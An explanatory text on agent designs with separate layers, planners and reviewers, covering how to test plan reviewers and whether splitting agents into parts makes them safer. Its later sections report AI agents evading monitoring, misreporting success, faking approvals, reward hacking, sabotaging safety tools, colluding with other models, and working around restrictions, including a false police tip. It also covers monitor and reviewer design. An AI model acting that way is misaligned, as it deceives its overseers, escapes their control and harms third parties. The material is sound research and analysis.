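In a three-layer robot, the deliberator can influence the motors only through the layers below it. Ferguson's *TouringMachines* (1992) instead gives every layer its own connection to the sensors and motors. Its agents are simulated vehicles that must reach a destination on time among obstacles, traffic lights and other vehicles. A reactive layer responds to immediate dangers, a planning layer works out routes, and a modelling layer predicts conflicts, such as with another vehicle's path, and proposes ways to avoid them.

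The layers run concurrently, but a clock divides time into short slices. At the start of each slice, the layers receive the sensors' observations. Each layer may then submit one command, such as a change of speed or direction, and the vehicle carries out at most one of them. Two kinds of rule settle conflicts between layers. Censor rules hide particular observations from particular layers at the start of a slice, and suppressor rules delete commands at the end.

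For example, the reactive layer normally steers away from lane markings. If the vehicle intends to overtake, it has to cross one, so a suppressor rule deletes the reactive layer's command and lets another layer's command through. Each layer receives confirmation when its command has been carried out, but otherwise works much as if it were alone. This makes the layers easier to write and test separately, and if a higher layer fails, the lower ones can still handle some tasks.

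The designer therefore has to make the difficult decisions in advance, when writing the rules that ensure no more than one command is left. With three layers, there are four combinations in which two or more submit a command. With five layers there are 26, and the right choice in each may depend on the situation.

A censor rule can also remove a protection. Suppose the warehouse robot has a rule that hides the spill from its reactive layer because the planning layer is supposed to steer around it. If the planning layer is late, nothing keeps the robot out of the liquid. Forbidding any rule from hiding a hazard from the part that stops the robot would be safer, though it would cause some unnecessary stops.

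### T-REX

Engineers at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute built T-REX, the Teleo-Reactive Executive, for underwater vehicles that are out of contact for hours. It divides the agent into as many control loops, called reactors, as the task needs. *On the Efficient Synthesis of Deliberation and Reaction* (2008) defines each reactor partly by two lengths of time. The latency λ is the longest it may deliberate, and the look-ahead π is the length of time its plan covers. At time τ, the reactor plans for the period from τ + λ to τ + λ + π. It leaves out the next λ because that time will have passed before the plan is ready.

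One underwater vehicle had four reactors. A mission manager planned the whole mission and could take minutes to do so. A navigator and a science operator looked about a minute ahead and had one second to deliberate. An executive passed commands to the vehicle without deliberating.

Conflicts are easier to settle in T-REX because every changing fact, such as the vehicle's depth, belongs to exactly one reactor. Other reactors can receive reports about that fact or request a future value, but only the owner determines its value. At every tick of a shared clock, the agent passes on new requests and makes the reactors' views of the present consistent, though their views of the future may still differ. It spends the rest of the tick deliberating in small steps.

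If an observation contradicts a plan, the observation takes precedence. Suppose the navigator's plan puts the vehicle within 0.3 metres of the surface, where it can get a satellite fix, but the executive reports a depth of 1 metre. The navigator has to discard that predicted position and, if necessary, find another plan.

T-REX also has a rule for planning that runs late. Suppose the warehouse robot's route planner has a latency of one minute and a look-ahead of ten. At 14:00 it starts planning for 14:01 to 14:11. If it is still working at 14:01, T-REX deletes the unfinished plan, keeps the observations, and has the reactor plan again for the same goals. If T-REX still can't make a reactor's record of the present consistent, it takes that reactor offline along with every reactor that depends on it. The others, which may include the ones responsible for safety, keep running.

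To get these guarantees, the designer can't let two reactors depend on each other, even indirectly. Suppose goal vetting needs the planner's estimate of a route's energy use, and the planner needs the amount of energy that vetting has set aside. The designer then can't put vetting and planning in separate reactors that each own one of those figures. Keeping the reactors in agreement also takes computation at every tick, and in the worst case the work for one reactor grows with the square of the number of facts it tracks.

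In trials at sea, a vehicle running T-REX had to surface every 100 seconds. On one mission it reached its first destination with time left before it next had to surface, so it started towards the second. In 2009 T-REX also controlled a wheeled robot that opened doors and plugged itself into a standard electrical outlet. These demonstrations show that the design works on real machines, but they don't show how it compares with the alternatives.

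| Design | Who decides | How it settles conflicts | If planning is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer robots | The deliberator in 3T, the sequencer in ATLANTIS; the controller handles immediate safety | Only the controller drives the motors | The controller and sequencer carry on |
| TouringMachines | Any layer can propose an action | The designer's rules hide observations and delete commands | The other layers act without it |
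| T-REX | The reactor that owns the fact in question | Observations override expectations | The reactor loses its plan and starts again |

### Approving a plan from an old snapshot

None of these designs has a separate plan reviewer. Adding one that runs at its own pace creates a new way to fail.

Suppose the reviewer checks plans against a snapshot of the warehouse records, so that the data doesn't change during a check. Its latest snapshot is from 14:00, and the spill report arrives at 14:01. At 14:02 the reviewer starts checking the route through aisle 3, finds every precondition satisfied, and approves the plan at 14:02:30. The planner and the reviewer have both reasoned correctly, but the robot sets off towards a wet floor because the approval relied on information that was two and a half minutes old.

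One remedy is to number the versions of the warehouse records. The 14:00 snapshot might be version 41, and the spill report creates version 42. The approval includes the number 41, so the robot can detect that something has changed and ask for a new review. But irrelevant changes also cancel approvals. If the records change at random every 20 seconds on average, a 30-second review has only a 22% chance of finishing before the next change. The robot would need four or five reviews on average, taking more than two minutes, to get a usable approval. Numbering only the facts the plan depends on, such as the state of aisle 3 and the positions of the pallets, avoids most of these cancellations. If those facts change every ten minutes on average, the chance rises to 95%. However, someone has to list those facts, and a change to a fact missing from the list will go unnoticed.

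An approval can also expire, as the data in Alfred's controller did. The time limit has to run from the snapshot. With a one-minute limit and a 14:00 snapshot, the minute is over before the reviewer begins. If the minute ran from the approval instead, the robot could use the approval until 14:03:30. Expiry needs no list of relevant facts, but it doesn't depend on whether anything has changed. A spill ten seconds after the snapshot would go undetected for most of the minute, while a good plan would need a new approval every minute. A 40-minute job would need about 40 reviews of 30 seconds each, which would use up all of the robot's spare time if it stood still for them.

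The robot can also check each action's preconditions again just before it acts. At the entrance to aisle 3, it would have seen the liquid and turned back, even if nobody had reported the spill. But it has to drive to the aisle to find out, and it needs a sensor that can detect the problem. The check also covers only the next action. If the pallets are heavier than the planner assumed, the robot may pass the check before each of its four deliveries and then fail the check before its return to the charger, when it is too late to fix the problem.

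Somebody could still spill something after the last check, while the robot is halfway down the aisle. The robot therefore needs a fast stop, like Alfred's safety routine, that works without a plan, a review or a reply from another part. False alarms, such as a shadow on the floor, will sometimes halt the robot and delay the delivery. Stopping can also be the wrong response, as Alfred's collisions showed, and a robot that stops in front of a fire exit creates a new hazard. The designer has to choose a safe default for each situation, and another part still has to decide what the robot does next.

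For the warehouse robot, a check before each action and a fast stop are worth having in any case. Version numbers on the relevant facts would protect the rest of the plan, and expiry times would cover facts that no sensor monitors, such as whether a cleaner is still on duty.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

Version numbers fail if a change arrives between a program's check and its next step. NASA discovered this on a spacecraft in flight.

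The Remote Agent was a set of AI programs that controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 as an experiment in May 1999. A planner made plans from high-level goals, an executive carried out the plans, and a diagnostic program worked out the spacecraft's state and suggested repairs. The executive ran many tasks at the same time.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May. It handled a simulated fault in which the camera would not switch off, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, the team realized that the Remote Agent had not ordered the engine to stop when it should have. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the rest of the Remote Agent and the spacecraft were healthy.

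The cause was a race, meaning that the result depended on which of two concurrent processes got to a certain point first. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty code. One process had to respond to events from another. To avoid missing an event while it was busy, it kept a count of the events it had dealt with and compared this with the current total. If the total had gone up, it carried on working. If not, it went to sleep until the next event. The steps happened in this order:

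| Step | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the counts and finds nothing new | |
| 2 | | Sends an event, which raises the total |
| 3 | Goes to sleep to wait for an event | |
| 4 | | Waits for an event that only A can send |

The event in step 2 didn't wake A because A wasn't asleep yet. After step 4, the processes were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code that other processes can't interrupt. If the comparison and the decision to sleep are both inside one, B can send its event before or after them, but not in between.

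A warehouse robot could fail in the same way if the reviewer finds no new plan, the planner then submits one, and the reviewer goes to sleep without seeing it while the planner waits for a verdict. The designer can prevent this with a critical section, and can limit the damage from similar mistakes by having the reviewer wake up every 30 seconds to check for plans. A critical section can keep other programs from changing the record of aisle 3 between a check and an action, but it can't prevent physical changes in the aisle, such as a container starting to leak.

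The engineers first used the executive's low-level commands to collect information, then ended the experiment on Tuesday afternoon. The engine shut down through a back-up command that the Remote Agent had issued when switching it on (Rayman, 1999, *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*). This is another form of stop that bypasses deliberation. Because the agent had arranged it in advance, it still worked after the executive had stopped.

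By late that afternoon the team had found the missing critical section. A separate group at NASA's Ames Research Center then tested whether a model checker could have found it. A model checker is a program that explores every order in which concurrent processes can take their steps. The group received the source code on Friday, knowing only that the problem involved communication between the planner and the executive. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines and gave them to a second team within the group without revealing what they suspected. On Sunday the second team had a simplified model of the code, and the model checker reported the deadlock.

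In 1997 the Ames group had checked another part of the executive and found five errors, one of which had exactly this pattern. But that check was a trial of the method, and programmers had not yet written the code that later failed in flight. Nayak and colleagues report that the race had never gone wrong in thousands of runs on the ground. Testing on that scale can easily miss a rare fault. One that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 74% chance of never appearing in 3,000.

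The team quickly wrote a fix, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. They judged the deadlock very unlikely to recur in a short run. On Friday the uncorrected Remote Agent completed the remaining 30% of its objectives in a six-hour experiment.

Another problem during that run was that a message confirming a change in the engine's state never reached the Remote Agent, so its record of the engine's state was no longer correct. The mismatch was harmless, and repeating the readings at intervals would have prevented it. T-REX would need the same precaution because it treats a fact as unchanged until a new observation arrives. If the message about the spill were lost, every part of a robot running T-REX would continue to treat aisle 3 as dry.

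### Slow models and fast controllers

Some recent robots also divide the work by speed, but between neural networks. The robotics company Figure described one such system for humanoid robots in *Helix* (2025). A model with 7 billion parameters interprets images and spoken instructions 7 to 9 times a second. A smaller network, with 80 million parameters, sends commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second. The large model keeps updating a set of numbers that represents what the robot should do, and the small network uses the latest version without waiting for a new one.

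At these speeds, the small network acts about 25 times on each update, so its instructions are always slightly old. Figure dealt with this in training by delaying the large model's input to match the delay in real use, so the small network learned to act on slightly outdated instructions. This is a good remedy for short, predictable delays. It would probably help less if the large model sometimes took ten times as long as usual, and the instructions still can't account for a spill that the large model hasn't yet processed.

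Many robot models produce a short sequence of movements at a time, and the robot may pause or jerk between sequences. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) addresses this with a method that computes the next sequence while the robot is still carrying out the current one. The method holds fixed the movements that the robot will make before the computation finishes, then fills in the rest to continue smoothly from them. T-REX leaves the next λ out of its plans for much the same reason. In tests on 12 simulated tasks and 6 real tasks with two-armed robots, the method worked well despite delays and achieved high success rates on precise tasks such as lighting a match.

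Adding a fast part does not guarantee good results, as the poor scores of one version of AgileThinker showed. Dividing an agent into fast and slow parts also does not separate the four jobs. In Helix, the large model interprets the instruction and guides the robot's movements, but no separate component vets the goal or reviews the plan. A designer who wanted those checks would have to add them, along with a rule for what the fast network does while it waits.

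### Several language-model workers at once

Language-model agents can also divide a task among several models that work concurrently. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system in which a lead model breaks a question into parts and gives them to other models, which search at the same time and report back. With Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 on Anthropic's internal research test. Running searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

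The system also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. In Anthropic's analysis of another test, token count alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from doing more work rather than from dividing it among several models. Research questions also suit this approach unusually well, because two workers can read different documents without interfering with each other.

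The lead model in that system waited for a whole group of workers to finish before it continued. This keeps coordination simple, but one slow worker can hold up everything. If each worker has a 90% chance of finishing within a minute, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 73% for three workers and 35% for ten. The lead model could instead use whatever results have arrived by a deadline. For the warehouse robot, that would work well when several workers are looking for routes, because one good route is enough, but it would be a mistake to continue without the plan reviewer's result.

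Workers that act on the world can conflict even when each is careful. Suppose one worker arranges the delivery and another the cleaning, and both read the battery level at the same moment. The robot has enough charge for either job but not both. Each worker correctly concludes that there is enough for its own job and goes ahead, so together they commit the robot to using more charge than it has. Giving each worker a more capable model would not solve this, because neither can see what the other is about to do.

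The T-REX rule would solve this problem. One part owns the battery, and the workers have to request charge from that part. If the delivery worker requests charge first, the owner reserves 28 units and refuses the cleaning worker's request. The owner could be a few lines of ordinary code. The drawback is that the first worker to request charge gets it, even if its goal matters less, so workers should request charge only for goals that have already passed vetting.

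The Remote Agent's executive used a similar method, in which a task had to lock a property of the spacecraft before changing it. This kept one task from switching the camera on while another was switching it off. But one error the Ames group found in 1997 was that a task interrupted just as it was releasing a lock could end without releasing it. In the warehouse, a worker that crashed the same way would leave 28 units reserved for a delivery that nobody was making. The owner could let reservations expire after a few minutes unless the worker renewed them. But if the worker was only slow, the owner might give the same charge to the cleaning while the robot was already on its way with a pallet.

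## Testing the design and its claim to safety

Suppose the warehouse robot completes 50 of 100 test jobs. That figure doesn't show which of the four parts to fix. It also doesn't show how safe the robot is, because standing idle at the charger and dropping a pallet each count as one failure. Safety scores have limits too. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

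### Scoring each part

The tester can give each part correct input, so that an earlier part's mistakes don't count against it. The results might look like this:

| Part | Input | What the tester measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal proposer | Requests and sensor reports | Jobs in which it listed every goal that mattered | 95% |
| Goal vetting | A complete list of candidates | Jobs in which it decided correctly | 90% |
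| Planner | A goal that people agree is right | Plans that are valid and acceptable | 80% |
| Plan review | Plans of known quality | Bad plans caught; good plans rejected | 80%; 5% |

If the parts fail independently and the robot gets one attempt at each job, it should complete 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 65%, of its jobs. It completed only 50, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The tester should look at the hand-offs between parts. Perhaps the planner receives an old battery reading, or the description of the spill loses a detail on the way to vetting. The tester could locate the problem by replacing the correct inputs with real ones, one hand-off at a time.

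### Removing one part at a time

Mondal and colleagues removed MAP's modules one by one to see which mattered. For the robot, the tester can replace a part with a trivial version, such as a reviewer that approves everything, and rerun the jobs in simulation.

By the figures above, removing the reviewer would raise completed jobs from 65% to 68%, because nothing would reject good plans. But the robot would also carry out about 17 bad plans per 100 jobs instead of 3. A tester who counted only completed jobs would conclude that the reviewer made the robot worse, so the test has to record damage as well.

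If removing a part changes nothing, the part may be useless, the test jobs may never have needed it, or another part may do the same work. For example, if vetting and review both add up the battery units needed, either one can stop the robot from taking on 33 units of work with 30 units of charge. Only removing both would leave it stranded. It is therefore worth removing parts in pairs too, and four parts make only six pairs.

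### Planting bad goals and bad plans

Ordinary records may contain few bad goals and plans, so the tester has to plant some, with the motors disconnected. Each should have one fault, to show which check failed. For vetting, the planted goals could include:

- a pallet due at the dock in five minutes, when a trip takes ten
- cleaning the spill on top of the delivery, with too little charge for both
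- twenty minutes spent polishing the charger
- mopping up a chemical that only trained staff may handle.

The planted plans could include one that sends the robot through the wet aisle, one that delivers the wrong pallets and one that doesn't return the robot to its charger. The tester also needs goals and plans that look odd but are good, to measure how often the robot wrongly rejects them.

Even a reviewer that catches all 50 faulty plans planted in a test could still miss up to about 6% of such plans, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 planted plans without a miss. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of fault the tester thought of.

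Language-model agents may also behave differently in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved its score substantially in opposite directions. A model's guess about what a test is for may therefore explain part of the gap.

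The robot's reviewer might mistake a planted plan for a test of speed and overlook the wet floor, which it would have noticed during real work. Another system might catch more problems in tests than in real work. People should therefore label a sample of real goals and plans, so that the tester can compare the system's scores on real and planted cases.

### Checking actions against the approved plan

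Reviewing a plan achieves little if the robot then does something else. The reviewer should store each plan it approves, and a separate program should compare the robot's logged movements with that plan. If the approved plan is to bring pallet 2 through aisle 4 and the robot carries it through aisle 3, the robot fails the check, even if the pallet arrives on time. The program should also look for approved steps the robot skipped, such as returning to the charger. The check should always exempt the fast stop. When the agent fills a gap in a partial plan, the new steps need their own approval.

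The log has to come from the motors or tools, because an agent's own account may be wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success each occurred in around 2% of sessions. Some agents merged code changes without authorization or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

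The comparison can also run before each action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that runs at this point, though it looks for a model trying to escape a test environment, not for departures from a plan. When it detects an escape attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### The Goal-Plan-Action framework

Ordinary code can compare a robot's movements with a formal plan. Many language-model agents plan in prose, so the comparison takes judgment. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, gave this work to language models acting as judges. Their Goal-Plan-Action framework looks for failures where an agent's goal, plan and actions don't agree, and it has seven metrics:

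| Metric | Question |
|---|---|
| Goal Fulfillment | Did the result satisfy the user's goal? |
| Plan Quality | Was the plan a good way to reach the goal? |
| Tool Selection | Did the plan use the best tool for each step? |
| Plan Adherence | Did the agent do what it had planned? |
| Tool Calling | Was each call valid, and did the agent read the result correctly? |
| Logical Consistency | Did each step follow from the earlier information and instructions? |
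| Execution Efficiency | Did the agent avoid unnecessary steps? |

A robot can score well on goal fulfillment and poorly on plan adherence, or the reverse. It fulfills its goal with poor adherence when it delivers the right pallets through the wrong aisle. If the plan itself is for the wrong pallets, the robot can follow it perfectly and the customer still won't get the right ones.

The main test used records from a research agent that plans explicitly. Experts had labelled 281 errors in the 59 records in the test set. Six judges, one for each metric except Goal Fulfillment, together found 267 of the errors (95%) and located 241 (86%) exactly. A single judge looking for every kind of error found at most 154 (55%) and located at most 138 (49%). Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to dividing the judging by metric. But the six judges also had worked examples to follow, and more judges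 means more chances to find each error, so the division may not explain the whole improvement.

They also had people score the records from 0 to 3, as the judges did. The agreement figures below treat scores of 1 and 2 as the same:

| Judge | Labelled errors found | Flags that matched a labelled error | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Calling | 97% | 88% | 73% |
| Tool Selection | 97% | 65% | 87% |
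| Execution Efficiency | 93% | 76% | 36% |
| Plan Adherence | 89% | 52% | 86% |
| Logical Consistency | 83% | 76% | 88% |
| Plan Quality | 71% | 37% | 70% |

Average agreement was 73%. In a smaller test on 17 records from a data-analysis agent made by Snowflake, where most of the researchers work, two of the judges agreed with people 82% of the time. The Execution Efficiency judge may have had low agreement in the main test because it sometimes marked an agent down for errors that had little to do with efficiency.

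The judge for Plan Quality, the metric closest to plan review, did worst. Experts had labelled only 14 such errors, of which the judge found 10, and its scores varied more between repeated runs than any other judge's. Some of the errors it flagged that the experts hadn't labelled may have been real, as the researchers found for the judges in general. A designer could still use this judge to flag plans for a person to review, but shouldn't let it approve plans on its own.

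The result also depends on who checks the judges. The Tool Calling judge was credited with finding 97% of errors when people checked its answers, but 79% when another language model did.

The framework takes the user's goal as given, so it doesn't score goal proposal or vetting, and it has no metric for whether a reviewer was right to approve a plan. It also can't score plans that an agent doesn't record. The Snowflake agent and a coding agent in a further test didn't show explicit plans, so the researchers couldn't use the Plan Quality and Plan Adherence judges on them. A designer who wants these two scores has to make the agent record its plans. Testing the parts that the framework doesn't score also requires planted goals and plans.

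### Three arguments that separation makes agents safer

Separate parts are easier to repair and inspect. Some researchers also argue that separation helps with alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, contrasts a single agent whose goals and plans are internal, and perhaps unreadable, with an "open agency" that divides the work much as an organization does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

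1. People supply goals as prompts, and various models respond with many different plans, most of which are never used.
2. Independent evaluators help people choose a plan, which has to be readable because other systems will carry it out.
3. Separate agents carry out the plan in small steps, with limits on time and budget, while independent monitors guide revisions.
4. A fault in one system therefore has to get past several others before it does serious damage.
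5. Conclusion: people can use capable but imperfectly aligned models for important work more safely this way than by relying on a single agent.

Drexler is describing roles, and one very capable model could fill several of them. He accepts that single agents may be efficient and cause no problems in narrow tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving. That would cover the warehouse robot's steering. His argument for separating roles applies better to building a factory or deciding what a fleet of robots should do.

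Herd (2023), in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, makes a narrower proposal. Before the agent acts, the program starts new copies of a language model and asks them how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Further copies estimate how likely those outcomes are. If the averaged estimates pass a threshold, the agent revises the plan or asks a person. The argument is:

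1. A model capable of producing a harmful plan is often also capable of recognizing one.
2. A new copy hasn't taken part in the reasoning behind the plan, so only the plan's description can influence it.
3. If nobody trains the agent further by reinforcement learning, nothing directly pushes the planner towards deception.
4. Developers will want to check whether plans work anyway, so checking their safety adds little extra expense.
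5. Conclusion: internal review is a practical extra layer of safety.

Herd doesn't think this layer is reliable enough for an agent to run without outside review.

Herd has also proposed concentrating on the subsystem that steers an agent, which sets its goals or evaluates the outcomes it predicts. In the warehouse robot, this would be mainly goal vetting. The argument is:

1. The steering subsystem produces much of an agent's goal-directed behavior, while the rest supplies knowledge and skills.
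2. It is simpler to align than the whole agent. For a language-model agent, people can write the top-level goals in plain language, including a goal of accepting correction.
3. The rest of the agent follows it and has no conflicting aims.
4. Conclusion: aligning the steering subsystem goes a long way towards aligning the agent.

Herd expects this to produce only a rough match with human values, and leaves open whether a rough match is good enough or would last as the agent learns.

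### Training the whole agent on outcomes

All three arguments weaken if developers train the assembled agent on its results. Suppose the robot earns a reward for fast deliveries. Its reviewer has no rule about fire exits, and 2% of the planner's routes happen to block one and save a minute. Training makes quick, approved routes more common, including the ones that block exits. If their share rises to 30%, the reviewer will miss 15 times as many of them, although nobody has changed the reviewer and no part is trying to deceive another. Leaving the reviewer's verdict out of the reward doesn't solve this, because a rejected plan never leads to a delivery, so it earns no reward.

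Experimental evidence suggests that this kind of training can have serious unintended effects. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic study, published in November 2025, in which a model trained on real coding environments began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to. The study's title links these behaviours to reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the intended task. The result makes the objection more plausible, but it doesn't show that a planner learned to satisfy a separate reviewer.

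Herd proposes avoiding such training. This was easy in 2023, when a typical language-model agent was a program that called an already trained model. But many developers now train agents by reinforcement learning because it improves performance, as it did for the agents that learned when to plan and how long to think.

A designer could instead train the planner without the reviewer and add the reviewer only when the robot starts work. Training then couldn't reward the planner for getting past the reviewer. This reasoning seems correct, but neither Drexler's essay nor Herd's tests it, and training the parts separately gives up some of the benefits of training them together. The problem would also return if the designer later retrained the planner on plans the reviewer had approved, though such retraining is less risky with a sound validator.

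People can also put pressure on the reviewer. Herd concedes that developers will want to avoid a review that uses too many resources or vetoes too many plans.

### Plans and the reasoning behind them

A reviewer can read a plan, but the plan may not reveal why the agent chose it. Herd acknowledges that models told to think step by step sometimes give the same answer even when someone changes the steps, so the written steps can't have determined the answer. He suggests giving each model a smaller piece of the problem, so that less of the reasoning is hidden.

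More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be simulated. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. A reviewer who attributed the model's behavior to a belief that everything was simulated would have predicted a larger change. However, this evidence comes from one model in one kind of exercise.

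Drexler has a good reply about actions. If a separate system carries out the plan and receives nothing else, the plan determines what happens, whatever reasoning produced it. The tester can confirm this by changing aisle 4 to aisle 5 in the approved plan and seeing whether the robot goes to aisle 5. If it still goes to aisle 4, something other than the plan is controlling it. The reply doesn't help when a plan's steps don't reveal its harmful purpose. The reviewer then has to predict the consequences itself.

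### One model supervising another

Parts built on the same model may make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is an example. In the second phase of this experiment, a version of Claude named Claudius ran small shops in Anthropic's offices. Claudius had earlier lost money and given discounts too freely, so Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a manager, "Seymour Cash", built on the same model. The manager set sales targets and decided whether to grant Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

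Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits, which both give up all the revenue from a sale. A tester who measured only discounts would have judged the manager a success. Anthropic suspected that the shop began to make money despite the manager.

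In one case, an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor its manager saw a problem until a member of staff told them that US law bans such contracts. Anthropic concluded that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which made sense because both ran on the same model.

Other changes helped more. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, using research tools that gave it information it had previously lacked. A separate agent with a clearly defined role took over custom merchandise.

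The project can't show how much of the trouble came from using the same model for both agents, because the researchers kept changing the models, tools and instructions, and had no comparable shop with a manager built on a different model. A different model might also have missed the onion law. The approval rate doesn't answer the question either, since nobody reported how many of the approved requests the manager should have denied.

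Herd and Drexler both recommend using different kinds of model, and the earlier reviewer calculation shows why this could help. Planting bad plans is an easy way to test whether it does. Suppose two candidate reviewers check the same 50 bad plans and each misses 10. If their mistakes were independent, about 2 plans would get past both. If 8 get past both, the second reviewer adds little, even if another company built it.

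A reviewer might favor the planner as well as share its ignorance. In case studies from summer 2026, Anthropic described models that acted against a user's instructions in order to protect another model or shape an evaluation, and an agent that mislabelled a transcript. A reviewer with a similar bias could pass a test of its knowledge and still approve bad plans.

### Harmless parts in a harmful whole

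One reader of Drexler's essay objected that an agency made of mostly aligned parts might still not be aligned as a whole. The reader expected, for example, strong pressure within the agency to obtain a larger budget.

Something similar could happen in the warehouse. Suppose the robot shares one charger with several others. Each time it runs low, its proposer suggests booking the charger a little longer. Vetting approves this because it protects a delivery, the planner makes the booking, and the reviewer finds nothing wrong. After a hundred such decisions, the robot occupies the charger for most of the day and the others can't work. It behaves as if it wanted to control the charger, although none of its parts has that goal.

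Another reader replied that an agent that deceived people would leave a record, and that other agents would check and carry out its plans. The objector answered that the worry was about the whole system, not lying. The charger example supports the objector, since every record in it is accurate.

Drexler's limits on time and budget are a better reply. If a person allows each robot 60 minutes at the charger per day, its bookings can't exceed that, whatever the parts propose. Such limits work only for resources that somebody thought to restrict. Scoring the parts separately can't reveal the problem, so the tester also needs to run the whole system for long periods and keep running totals of what it uses and whom it affects. Neither reader offered an experiment, and the question remains open.

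### Agents that worked around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models acting on real websites in ways their users hadn't intended. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented tip.

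The model was proposing its own goals and acting on them, with its instructions serving as the vetting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. Explicit rules in a system such as GRACE could have the same gap until somebody noticed it. A permission test based on who would receive the form and what they would do with it would have been more likely to stop the tip.

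Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police had already marked it as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. A record of an agent's actions is of little use if nobody examines it in time.

Anthropic attributes most of the other cases to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This matters for plan review because the trouble may start only after a harmless, approved plan fails. If the robot finds a locked gate at aisle 4, it should treat a route through a door marked "staff only" as a new plan and send it to the reviewer, along with the reason the old plan failed. The robot should also be able to report that it can't finish the job.

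These cases can't show whether a separate reviewer would have prevented the actions, or how often such behavior occurs, because they are individual incidents rather than a comparison of agents with and without a reviewer. Anthropic says their real-world impact was minimal. It has since built tools that blocked all of the described cases in tests, but it already knew about those cases, so the tests are weak evidence that the tools would block a new workaround. Anthropic also concedes that alignment training alone isn't sufficient, at least in the short term, which is a reason to have checks outside the model.
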